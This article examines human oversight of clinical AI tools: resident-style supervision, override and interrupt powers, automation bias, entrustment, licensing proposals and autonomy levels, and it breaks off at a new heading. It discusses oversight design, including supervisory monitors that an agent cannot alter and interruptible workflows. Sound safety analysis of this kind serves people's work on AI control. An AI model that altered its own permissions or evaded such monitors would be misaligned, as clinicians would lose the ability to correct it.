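# Human oversight of clinical AI tools: the supervision model and interruptible workflows

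## Clinical AI tools and how clinicians supervise one another

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning or a language model to inform, draft or carry out part of a patient's care. Hospitals and clinics use these tools to estimate risks, read scans, write notes and question patients, and some tools now prepare or place orders. Usually a supervising clinician is accountable for the result and reviews the tool's work or watches it as it happens.

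Medicine has long held senior physicians responsible for the work of residents (doctors in specialty training), and in many places they also answer for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The proposal to supervise AI tools the way medicine supervises trainees builds on this practice. Whether it works for AI depends a good deal on what the tool does, because checking a number on a screen is a very different job from reviewing an order that has already reached the pharmacy.

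### What the tools do

The simplest tools are risk scores, which turn data from a patient's record into a number, such as the chance that the patient will deteriorate overnight or return to hospital within a month. A score affects care only if somebody acts on it. About seven in ten US hospitals ran predictive models inside their electronic health record in 2024, and nearly all of those hospitals used them to predict how inpatients would fare.

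Image-reading tools examine a scan, slide or photograph to mark a suspected finding, measure a structure, or move an urgent case up the queue. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised between 1995 and the end of 2025, including 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025, down from 85.5% in the previous three years. The count includes updated versions of older devices, and authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the product. The specialty label also does not determine who supervises a tool. Lee and Youn point out that emergency physicians or neurologists may act on a triage tool that the regulator classifies under radiology, and they may have less practice than a radiologist in reading the scan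 behind the alert.

Note-writing tools listen to a visit and draft the record of it, summarise a long chart, or propose a reply to a patient's message. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on practice, 72% had built at least one AI use into their work. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) Paperwork was the most common use, with 28% using AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, 28% to summarise charts and 19% to draft replies to patients, compared with 17% for help with diagnosis. Drafting carries risk too, because the next clinician to open the chart will probably take what it says as fact.

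Patients talk directly to chat systems that take medical histories. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, an experimental example that the team built at Google. The system first asks about symptoms and medical background. It then lists possible diagnoses, asks further questions to tell them apart, and summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A second component checks every reply before the patient sees it and removes any individual medical advice, which the team defines as a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient's care. When the conversation ends, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient for a physician to review.

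An agent pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of an agent told to evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in the heart's blood supply. The agent must work out which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to interpret the results. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats autonomy as a separate matter that depends on how much control people keep, so an agent could plan twenty steps and still need human approval at each one.

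Kantor (2026), a dermatologist and biostatistician, argues in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* that supervising an AI agent is harder than checking a chatbot's answer. A careful reader can inspect a chatbot's text for mistakes. An agent's output, however, may rest on hundreds or thousands of intermediate results that the user never sees. The agent can act on an early mistake, pass it to other software, and base orders or documents on it. The supervisor then has to oversee the whole workflow, possibly after it has finished. Kantor's argument is easy to follow but includes no measurements.

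Vendors are moving in this direction anyway. Landi reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026) that the record-system company Epic now lets its agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Epic is also looking at agents for routine visits (Diaz, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, 2026). Pennic described in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (2026) how the note-writing company Heidi had turned its product into one that carries out tasks. A clinic that bought a drafting tool may therefore find itself supervising an agent after an upgrade. Research has not kept up with these products. Ardic's review, *Clinical AI agents* (2026), found mostly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective testing in routine care.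 Ardic also notes that human oversight is a safeguard somebody adds when putting an agent to use, not an ability built into the agent.

### How medicine supervises people

The education researcher Olle ten Cate traces clinical supervision to a paradox, described in the AMA's *What does it mean to be supervised?* Patients deserve the best available care, which experienced clinicians provide, but clinicians can gain experience only by treating patients. Supervision resolves this by having someone guide and support the trainee, observe and direct the work, and ensure that it is done correctly and safely, all "from a position of being in charge," in ten Cate's definition. Supervisors also assess trainees over months, so they can see whether a trainee improves with feedback, which a one-day exam cannot show.

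The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the supervision rules for residents in the United States, and its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) defines three levels. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or follows it live through a video or similar link. Under indirect supervision, the physician is immediately available to advise, without being present or watching, and can step up to direct supervision. At the loosest level, the physician reviews the care after the resident has delivered it and gives feedback. ACGME calls this level "oversight," which is unfortunate because writing on AI uses the same word for every way a person checks or controls a tool.

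First-year residents start under direct supervision. After that, the level depends on the resident's training and ability and on how complex and acutely ill the patient is, so the same resident may work alone with one patient and under supervision with the next. The programme director and faculty grant independence in stages, after the director has evaluated the resident against specific criteria. They must keep a supervisor and resident together long enough for the supervisor to judge the resident's skills. Residents must know the limits of their authority, and the programme must set out when they have to contact the supervisor. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient's care, remains ultimately responsible, and patients must be told who plays which role. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), a draft revision, keeps the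 three levels and would require each programme to maintain a supervision policy that defines when direct supervision is compulsory.

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are qualified clinicians, and the rules for supervising them are looser and far less uniform than those for trainees. In many US states they work under a written collaborative or supervisory agreement with a physician, which typically sets out what they may do and prescribe, when to consult the physician, and how the physician reviews charts afterwards. Other states let nurse practitioners practise without one. Vedadi and colleagues found no standard protocol to follow when they designed their system, because practice varied with the country, the jurisdiction, the practitioner's role and individual preference. The AMA brief reports a similar gap for physicians, with no consistent standards for supervising them outside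 education. Residency supervision has defined levels and a duty to assess, but much of the rest is local custom, so "supervise it as medicine supervises people" is an incomplete instruction.

All of these arrangements use co-signature, in which a senior clinician signs a junior's note, order or referral and so takes responsibility for it. Vedadi and colleagues note that some settings require this for prescriptions, diagnostic tests and specialist referrals. The timing matters more than the signature. If the pharmacy cannot act on an order until the senior signs it, the senior can still stop a mistake, whereas signing yesterday's note can at best lead to a correction. The signature does not show how closely the senior read the document in either case.

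### Three timings of oversight

Oversight of an AI tool can happen at three points, and each has a rough counterpart in the supervision of people.

| Timing | What the clinician does | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Authorises the output before it reaches the patient or the record | Co-signature on an order that waits for it |
| Live monitoring | Watches the tool at work and can step in | Direct supervision, in the room or by live link |
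| Review afterwards | Checks all completed cases or a sample | The "oversight" level for residents; chart review under a collaborative agreement |

The g-AMIE system uses approval before release. The physician sees the full transcript beside the draft note and proposed message, can edit the note and message, and then either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient in person. The review can take place hours after the conversation, so the physician does not have to sit through the interview, but the patient has to wait for an answer. Live monitoring avoids this wait and allows the earliest intervention, but it occupies a clinician for as long as the tool runs. Review afterwards takes the least time per case, but it may come too late for the patient whose case went wrong. Its main use is to find faults before they affect other patients.

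Writers on AI often describe a human as "in the loop" when the person takes an active part in each decision, and "on the loop" when the person monitors a system that runs by itself and intervenes if something looks wrong. These correspond roughly to approval before release and live monitoring. The labels can overlap, however. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add a third, "in command," for the person with ultimate authority. Their example is a researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects them. Their example of "in the loop" is a researcher who reviews the system's choice of trial participants, which is much the same job. The terms "approval before release" and "live monitoring" make it clearer when the person checks the system.

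Indirect supervision is missing from the table because it relies on residents to recognize when they are out of their depth and call for help. A tool needs a rule for handing cases to a person, and somebody has to write or train that rule in advance. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe such a design for reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. The system processes most reports alone and passes on those with coding discrepancies or doubts about seriousness or cause. This protects patients only as far as the rule picks out the cases the system would get wrong, and it does not catch errors the system makes with confidence.

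Pace is another difference. Kantor argues that medicine's safeguards against error, including apprenticeship, suit the modest speed at which people make mistakes. Many copies of one agent can run in parallel day and night, and they tend to fail in the same way because they share a model. A physician who reviews a resident's charts at the end of the week is checking one person's work, but by then the same fault in an agent could have affected every patient on the list.

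### Override, interrupt and automation bias

A supervising clinician who disagrees with a tool can override it, which means rejecting, changing or reversing its output or action, or interrupt it, which means pausing, redirecting or stopping it while it is still working. The European Union's AI Act lists these as separate powers. Its human-oversight rule for high-risk systems, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state," through a stop button or something similar.

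Suppose an agent is preparing a patient's discharge from hospital. Its tasks are to cancel the ward order for a blood thinner, write a prescription for use at home, send it to the pharmacy and book a blood test. A physician who thinks the dose in the draft prescription is too high can override the agent by lowering it. The physician might instead decide to keep the patient another night and interrupt the agent after it has cancelled the ward order but before it has sent the new prescription. Unlike the override, this interruption can leave the patient without the drug overnight, unless someone designed the workflow to restore the ward order or flag the gap.

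Neither power helps a clinician who does not notice that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The same article of the AI Act names this bias and requires overseers to remain aware of it, particularly where a system gives information or recommendations for a person to decide on. Most of the tools above are systems of this kind. A physician who has approved forty good drafts in a morning has good reason to expect the next one to be good as well. A better tool makes that expectation more reasonable, but it also gives the physician less practice in spotting faults.

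Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Green's 2022 argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to faulty tools. If that were true in medicine, adding a clinician would do little except provide someone to blame. Medicine's history of supervising trainees is more encouraging, at least where the supervisor knows the work and has time to look at it.

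Judging when a clinician's presence makes an AI tool safer takes more than a name on the record. For cases in which the tool was wrong, evaluators need to know how often the clinician noticed, whether there was still time and means to act, and whether the patient was better off as a result. They also need to examine cases in which the tool was right, because a clinician can override a correct output and leave the patient worse off than the tool alone would have.

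## Treating an AI tool as a supervised trainee

Under the supervision model, hospitals would treat an unproven AI tool as they treat a resident, with limited scope, observed work, graded independence, a duty to call for help and a senior clinician who answers for the result. A tool can do useful work before anyone has shown that it is reliable, and fully showing that requires using it on patients. The argument is that medicine already manages this problem with trainees and can manage it with software in the same way.

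*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that trust in an AI tool used for teaching should depend on the situation, as a supervisor's trust in a learner already does. A chatbot may be useful for practising history-taking but unsafe as the only source of feedback on how a student talks to patients. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a tool, or a second-year resident, is trustworthy in general.

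The argument for supervising an AI tool as a trainee holds only to the extent that the tool resembles one. Residency is safe partly because of its rules, which a hospital can copy, and partly because residents worry about harming people and remember being corrected. Anyone who supervises software this way has to find a substitute for those qualities.

### Entrustment

In medical education, entrustment is the decision to let a trainee do a specific task with less supervision. Supervisors make this decision separately for each unit of work, called an entrustable professional activity. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide for training medical physicists, gives the supervisor's question as "Do I trust this learner to do that clinical task?" To answer yes, the supervisor must believe that the trainee will report results honestly, admit mistakes, finish on time and know when to seek help, as well as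 knowing the facts and the steps.

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the same question about AI. The group includes ten Cate, whose account of supervision underlies much of the field. They would judge a tool on ability (accuracy at the task), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles), then place it on an entrustment scale made for AI, which sets how large a part it may play. They had educational tasks in mind, such as screening medical school applications. *AI-PACE*, a framework for teaching clinicians about AI, applies the idea to clinical training. It recommends that clinicians assess a tool's output as they would a junior colleague's work, which includes learning where the tool tends to fail. Language models, for example, summarise well but have trouble drawing meaning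 from patients' own accounts.

A hospital can judge a tool's ability fairly well by running it on a thousand past cases and counting the mistakes. Integrity and benevolence are harder to judge. When a resident hides an error, the supervisor learns something about the resident's character and watches more closely from then on. A supervisor who finds a made-up reference in a model's summary can infer much less about the next summary. One approach is to treat trust in a tool as indirect trust in the people behind it. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on diagnosing rare diseases, adopts this view from earlier work by Starke and colleagues. Integrity then becomes a question about the developer, such as whether it discloses known failures, and benevolence a question about whom the developer built the product to serve. Hospitals can address these questions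 through contracts and audits, but a clinician can't answer them by reading drafts on a ward.

The way supervisors entrust work to trainees is also less rigorous than the analogy implies. According to *It does not have to be either or!*, a paper on assessing competence in medicine, supervisors usually decide what to entrust without comprehensive structured observation or objective measurement. They rely partly on their impression of the trainee's conscientiousness and truthfulness. Such impressions are somewhat useful for judging people, but they are a poor guide to a language model, which can produce the same assured prose whether its answer is right or wrong. An AI tool therefore needs more formal testing than most residents get.

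Competence may not be the right basis for giving a tool more authority. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes "recoverability-gated entrustment" for AI that moves things in the physical world. A tool must show competence to be considered, but its authority depends on how well people could recover from its failures. The criteria are whether staff could detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences are limited. For example, if staff could not notice a patient's trapped arm in time to stop a machine that repositions patients in bed, the rule would call for restricting, redesigning or refusing the machine, however good its record. The framework is conceptual, and Liu and Liu say that it needs empirical validation. It does correct a weakness in the trainee analogy, since a long run of successes gives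 little indication of what will happen when a tool first fails.

### Licensing with a period of supervised practice

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) extends the analogy to law and proposes licensing general language models much as states license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A general language model fits this system badly because people can use it for almost anything. One company may also have built the model, another adapted it and a third supplied add-ons, which makes it unclear who answers to the regulator.

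Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a senior fellow, sets out the parallel step by step. A tool would first pass technical tests for defined competencies, the counterpart of board examinations. It would then do a "residency," a supervised pilot in a nationally accredited centre. Its licence would list the functions the tool may perform, in which patients and with how much autonomy, and include guidance on how clinicians should oversee each function. A hospital's AI committee would grant local privileges within that scope and could withdraw them or switch the tool off. Each year the developer would run updated tests and report clinical performance. A board would hear complaints and could put a tool on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined tools.

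Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel took up the idea in *JAMA* in April 2026, particularly for AI agents. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then see a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. If it performed adequately, it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

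Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients can be treated. In this view, only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would add capacity. Bergman therefore sees supervision as a stage the tool passes through, as a resident does.

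Many physicians object to licensing AI to practise independently. A resolution that reached the AMA in March 2026 called for model laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers," and to rule out AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The association's delegates passed a less absolute text in June, according to a news report in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). It calls for a study of licensing for autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, and for the AMA to affirm that the practice of medicine must remain under physician oversight. Bruce's *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (2026) reports that by October the AMA had a governance framework for agents, under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. This is close to what Bressman and Bergman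 want. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest in protecting their own position, but that does not settle whether the objection is right.

Licensing could also fail by being too lenient. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a think tank's template for state legislators, has licence classes and autonomy grades. It also guarantees applicants a final decision within 90 days of a complete application and requires a two-thirds vote of the licensing board for any rule that restricts what AI may do. A residency programme, by contrast, withholds independence until faculty have judged the resident ready. Two laws could therefore both "license AI like a doctor" but differ on who has to prove what.

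### The AI Resident

In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "digital servitude" to mean the attention that clinicians lose to fragmented computer systems and repetitive screen work. As a remedy, they propose an "AI Resident," an agent that works inside the hospital's existing workflow and follows a set protocol to prepare packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review. Each package links to the sources of its contents. Before a follow-up visit, for example, a package might contain recent blood results, a list of overdue tests and a draft letter, with each statement linked to the supporting chart entry. Reviewers can then check a doubtful claim without searching for its source, which makes them more likely to check it.

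The proposal also includes friction, meaning the time or effort an action requires. Software designers normally try to remove it, but Zhuang and colleagues would deliberately keep some at high-risk transitions, such as when a draft becomes an order. The clinician could skim the routine parts but would have to slow down where a mistake could hurt someone.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* makes a similar distinction for kidney care. Agents could automatically monitor laboratory values, identify missing tests and organise a patient's data within limits the institution sets. Explicit thresholds would determine which other actions need a clinician's confirmation and which the agent must escalate.

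Zhuang and colleagues do not try to maximise their agent's autonomy, so "resident" is a generous title for it. Real residents gain independence every year, while this agent looks more like a permanent first-year. The design avoids most of the difficulties of licensing because the agent never needs to act alone on anything dangerous. However, the hospital saves only preparation time, since a reviewer still has to read the agent's work. The article is an opinion piece, so its claim that this approach would give clinicians their attention back remains a prediction.

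### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical AI into five levels, from A0 to A4. Each level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can sit at several levels at once. The A2 example in the table is based on an Epic tool that can fill in sets of orders, described in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centres. The A3 example comes from another paper, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026).

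| Level | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Finds or organises information | Summarises five years of kidney results before a visit |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a course, without preparing an action that software could carry out | Suggests that the physician consider a lower dose of a blood thinner |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that goes ahead only when a clinician authorises it for that case | Fills in a set of orders for the physician to sign |
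| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within fixed limits, without a clinician's authorisation for each case | Reschedules a patient's blood test under a protocol that a clinician approved |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts its approach | Adjusts a patient's blood pressure medicines for months as readings come in |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the tool starts to prepare actions that a computer system can execute, so a careless click can do what previously took a deliberate decision and some typing. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. From A3 upwards, the clinician no longer approves actions before release and can only monitor them live or review them afterwards, unless the tool hands a case back. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes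 the same distinction between drafting an order set for approval and placing an order autonomously.

Liu and Liu's definition of A2 requires informed, case-specific authorisation. A physician who signs forty prepared orders with one click has authorised them legally, but has hardly made an informed decision about each one. By Liu and Liu's wording, that workflow operates at A3, regardless of how the vendor labels it. The level can also depend on a tool's settings. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them.

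Liu and Liu propose that the hospital write an "automation scope of practice" for each use, recording what the tool may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" would set out the evidence from the place of use that supports this authority and list the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions are not met, the hospital would withhold the action, move the tool down a level or suspend it. A tool does not have to move up, and A1 or A2 may be the right level for it permanently. Liu and Liu add that their worked applications illustrate how to classify tools and do not establish that delegated action is safe. Independent evaluators still need to test whether two people would assign the same tool the same level.

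Other sources use different numbers of levels. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) defines four, places most commercial products in the lower two, and argues that healthcare will not get the full value of AI without moving to the upper two. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also has four tiers, starting with a tier 0 for tasks that a physician should not delegate at all, such as high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify or could cause irreversible harm. Utah's draft law of November 2026 has three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Because these scales differ, a hospital whose vendor calls a product "level 2" should ask what the product does without a clinician's signature.

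### Where the analogy breaks

Examinations are a weaker guide to a model's ability than to a person's. Anyone who sits the medical licensing examination has also spent years around patients, so the score is a proxy for much that the questions do not cover. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* warns that a model may pass and still fail when it meets local protocols, ambiguous stories or missing information. Liu and Liu cite two contrasting results in their paper on long-running agents. AMIE, the Google system behind g-AMIE, planned treatment across simulated visits no worse overall than primary care physicians did. On PhysicianBench, a set of 100 long tasks in electronic health records, the best agent succeeded on 46%. The tests measure different abilities, so the results are not comparable, and newer agents may well do better on PhysicianBench. The results are still a reason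 to doubt that good clinical reasoning guarantees reliable execution.

Hospitals can address this problem by testing the tool on each task in the setting where it will be used. Bergman calls local validation non-negotiable, citing Epic's sepsis model as a lesson that a vendor's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients. Testing mostly takes staff time, which small hospitals have the least of.

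Indirect supervision relies on residents to call for help, and a confidence score can serve the same purpose in an AI tool. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) reviews systems that handle high-confidence cases and leave the rest to clinicians. One such approach improved sensitivity (the share of disease it catches) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists. Improving both is unusual because catching more disease usually means more false alarms. The paper argues for delegating only cases that meet set criteria.

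However, handing over well is a separate skill from finishing the job. On PatientAgentBench, another test that Liu and Liu cite, task-completion rates ranged from 93% to 100%, while triage-quality scores ranged from 32% to 88%. Liu and Liu conclude that an agent's own request for help is a useful extra signal but doesn't prove that the safeguards work. They want a supervisory service, separate from the agent's planning, to check for missed deadlines, forbidden actions and failed contact with patients. The agent must not be able to change that service's thresholds or its own permissions. This would only partly solve the problem, because a fixed rule can find an overdue test but will often miss a plausible wrong diagnosis.

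The risk of losing a career also gives a resident a reason to be careful. *Agentic Loafing* starts from the classical theory of delegation, in which people can safely hand over decisions because they can watch the results, punish misuse and choose agents who share their aims. The paper argues that an AI system has no objectives to share and cannot be fired, sued or held professionally accountable. A hospital can still monitor a tool by counting outcomes without understanding how the software reached them, and can test it on the same case a hundred times, which would be impractical with a resident. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it claims that opaque reasoning makes meaningful monitoring impossible. It is right about punishment, which licensing addresses only indirectly, by threatening the developer with the loss of its market. Suspending a tool protects later patients and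 gives the company a reason to be careful, but the tool itself does not fear consequences while handling a case, so limits on what it can do have to take the place of that fear.

Correcting a model also differs from correcting a resident. When a physician changes a dose the resident chose and explains why, the resident usually remembers with the next patient. Editing a model's draft improves that draft, but the model normally stays the same until its developer changes it. Hospitals can send their corrections to the vendor, but the eventual fix arrives as a new version, and the hospital gave its trust to the old one. A vendor can replace a model over a weekend, whereas a resident changes little in that time. Under Bressman and colleagues' annual retesting, a changed model could run for most of a year before anyone examined it again. It would be better to retest the tool at every significant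 update and return it to A2 until it passes, though this depends on the vendor announcing the update.

Of the differences between an AI tool and a trainee, repetition is the one a supervised pilot is least able to address, because a tool can repeat the same mistake across far more patients than any resident treats. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 2,000, and a clinic reviews 500 cases before granting a licence. The chance that the mistake never appears in those cases is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, reviewers would need about 6,000 cases. If the tool is then used on 100,000 patients, about 50 of them would be affected by the mistake. Hospitals can reduce the danger by expanding use in stages and pooling incident reports across sites, and the public database in the licensing proposal would help. Scale does have one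 advantage, since a single fix can reach every site at once, whereas each new class of residents has to learn the same lesson again.

Nobody can watch every step of a fast agent, and watching every step might not be enough. Liu and Liu give the example of a traveller who takes the blood thinner warfarin and is due for a blood test. Under an approved protocol, an agent briefly postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range, and closes the task. A supervisor could defend each action, but if closing the task deletes the only reminder, nobody follows up on the test, and the patient may go on taking a dose that has become dangerous. Liu and Liu propose concentrating human review at consequential points. When conditions have changed too much, or too little opportunity remains to correct the patient's care, the system would automatically suspend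 or narrow the agent's permissions until a clinician renews them. Residency has no such mechanism and seldom needs one, because residents get tired and go home. Liu and Liu say their proposed thresholds need clinical specification and testing.

### When the tool is better than its supervisor

Everything so far assumes that the senior knows more than the junior. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint in *JAMA*, rejects this assumption. It holds that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering medical information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It expects the gap to grow as models improve and physicians lose skills by relying on them. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, a human who steps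 in to correct the AI's errors is likely to make the results worse. The abstract appears on the website of Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and stands to gain if medicine accepts the argument.

Grover's *I became a good doctor by doing it badly first* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex diagnostic cases. Those with conventional resources scored 74% and those who could also use GPT-4, now an old model, scored only 76%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, the physicians consulted the model as a reference rather than reviewing its finished answers, so the trial tests supervision only indirectly. The cases were also presented in writing, with the relevant facts already collected.

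Whether supervision reduces errors depends on the tool's accuracy as well as the clinician's judgment. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly changes. The error rate under supervision is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so supervision helps only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. For example, a clinician who corrects half of the tool's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs would lower the error rate from 10% to 6.8% with one tool, but raise it from 2% to about 3% with a more accurate one.

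So the viewpoint describes a real possibility, which becomes more likely as tools improve but is not inevitable. A clinician who knows less than the tool overall can still help if they can recognise the tool's mistakes and leave the rest of its output alone. The formula also counts every error equally, but a supervisor who catches the few lethal ones may be worth having even if they also make a number of harmless changes.

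Parsons and Rodman answer the objection differently in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. They argue that deciding what to do next differs from these tasks because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often differ from the people in the trials behind a guideline, so departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation." A clinician who will answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose." Parsons reports no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

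The two sides disagree about treatment. The viewpoint counts following guidelines as a strength of AI, while Parsons and Rodman regard knowing when to depart from them as the physician's job. Their claim that accountability improves decisions is plausible, but it concerns how clinicians behave and needs to be measured. A critic could also reply that the law can hold a developer or a hospital responsible for a tool, as Bressman and colleagues propose for more autonomous uses. A company can pay damages, but it does not have to face the patient at the next visit as a physician does.

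Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician owns a decision only while still reasoning about it and holding a stake in the outcome. A physician who approves drafts all day without time to think does not meet that condition, so the argument gives little support to a hospital that wants a physician's signature on every AI output.

If a tool becomes reliably better than its supervisor at some task, a trainee is probably the wrong comparison. Family doctors regularly act on pathologists' reports without being able to read the slides. The doctor decides with the patient what to do about the result, and the pathologist is accountable for the reading. An AI tool in the pathologist's position would need a person or an institution to be accountable for its readings, and the family doctor could not check them.

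## What oversight needs in order to work

A clinician who is responsible for a tool's output can make it safer only under certain conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. An overseer needs causal power, the ability to step in and reduce a risk, and epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise the risk and deal with it. They also need self-control, which a person who is exhausted or drunk has lost, and fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet all four, so a better screen can't compensate for an exhausted reviewer. In practice, each condition comes in degrees, and a tired physician still catches some mistakes. The list is most useful for working out why a particular arrangement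 fails.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a similar list for medicine, which Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They argue that involving a clinician provides meaningful oversight only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has authority to challenge its recommendations, and can intervene in practice. Their list treats time as a separate condition and omits motivation, though it helps if the clinician also has a reason to intervene.

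### The four conditions in a clinic

Causal power depends on timing, as with co-signature, and also on rank. A night nurse may notice that an agent has booked a scan for the wrong patient and have a cancel button on the screen, but need a doctor's permission to press it. In clinical use, risky outputs must either wait for a person or be reversible by staff, and whoever is on duty must be allowed to reject an output without asking anyone. Stopping an agent partway through its work also requires technical controls that many products may lack.

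Epistemic access covers knowledge of both the patient and the tool. A physician checking an AI draft of their own visit note heard what the patient said, but the same physician checking a history taken by a chat system has only the transcript and can't see that the patient was sweating. The clinician also needs to know where the tool tends to fail and what its answer is based on. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* says physicians should get enough information to make sound decisions, which may include the sources behind a recommendation and a grade for the strength of the evidence.

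A tool's explanations do not always supply this knowledge. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found that the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the result, or a list of influential features. Researchers have rarely checked whether clinicians understand either. The same review describes a study in which experienced endoscopists classified 75.2% of bowel polyps correctly and the tool 71.6%. Where the two agreed, accuracy rose to 78.1%. A slightly less accurate tool can therefore provide a useful second reading, though probably only if the endoscopist forms a view before seeing the tool's result.

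Self-control depends mostly on workload and rest. A brief on diagnostic safety from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people rely too much on automation, particularly when they are short of time or have a lot to do. It also warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant if a model rarely makes errors, and miss the few that occur, a problem that rest alone will not solve. In a viewpoint excerpted in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" for similar reasons. Reviewers need protected time and a limit on how many outputs they review in a sitting, but an individual clinician can seldom arrange either.

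Whether reviewers have fitting intentions depends on the design of the job as well as on their character. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three people, from psychology and computer science, oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check where they had learned that the AI was weak, or to make sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. Some also liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which keeps a reviewer motivated but may draw attention away from the worst mistakes. The study was small, involved no clinicians, and examined how people experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught. It suggests that a hospital should give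 reviewers some say in where they look and avoid paying them per signature.

### Who oversees a head scan

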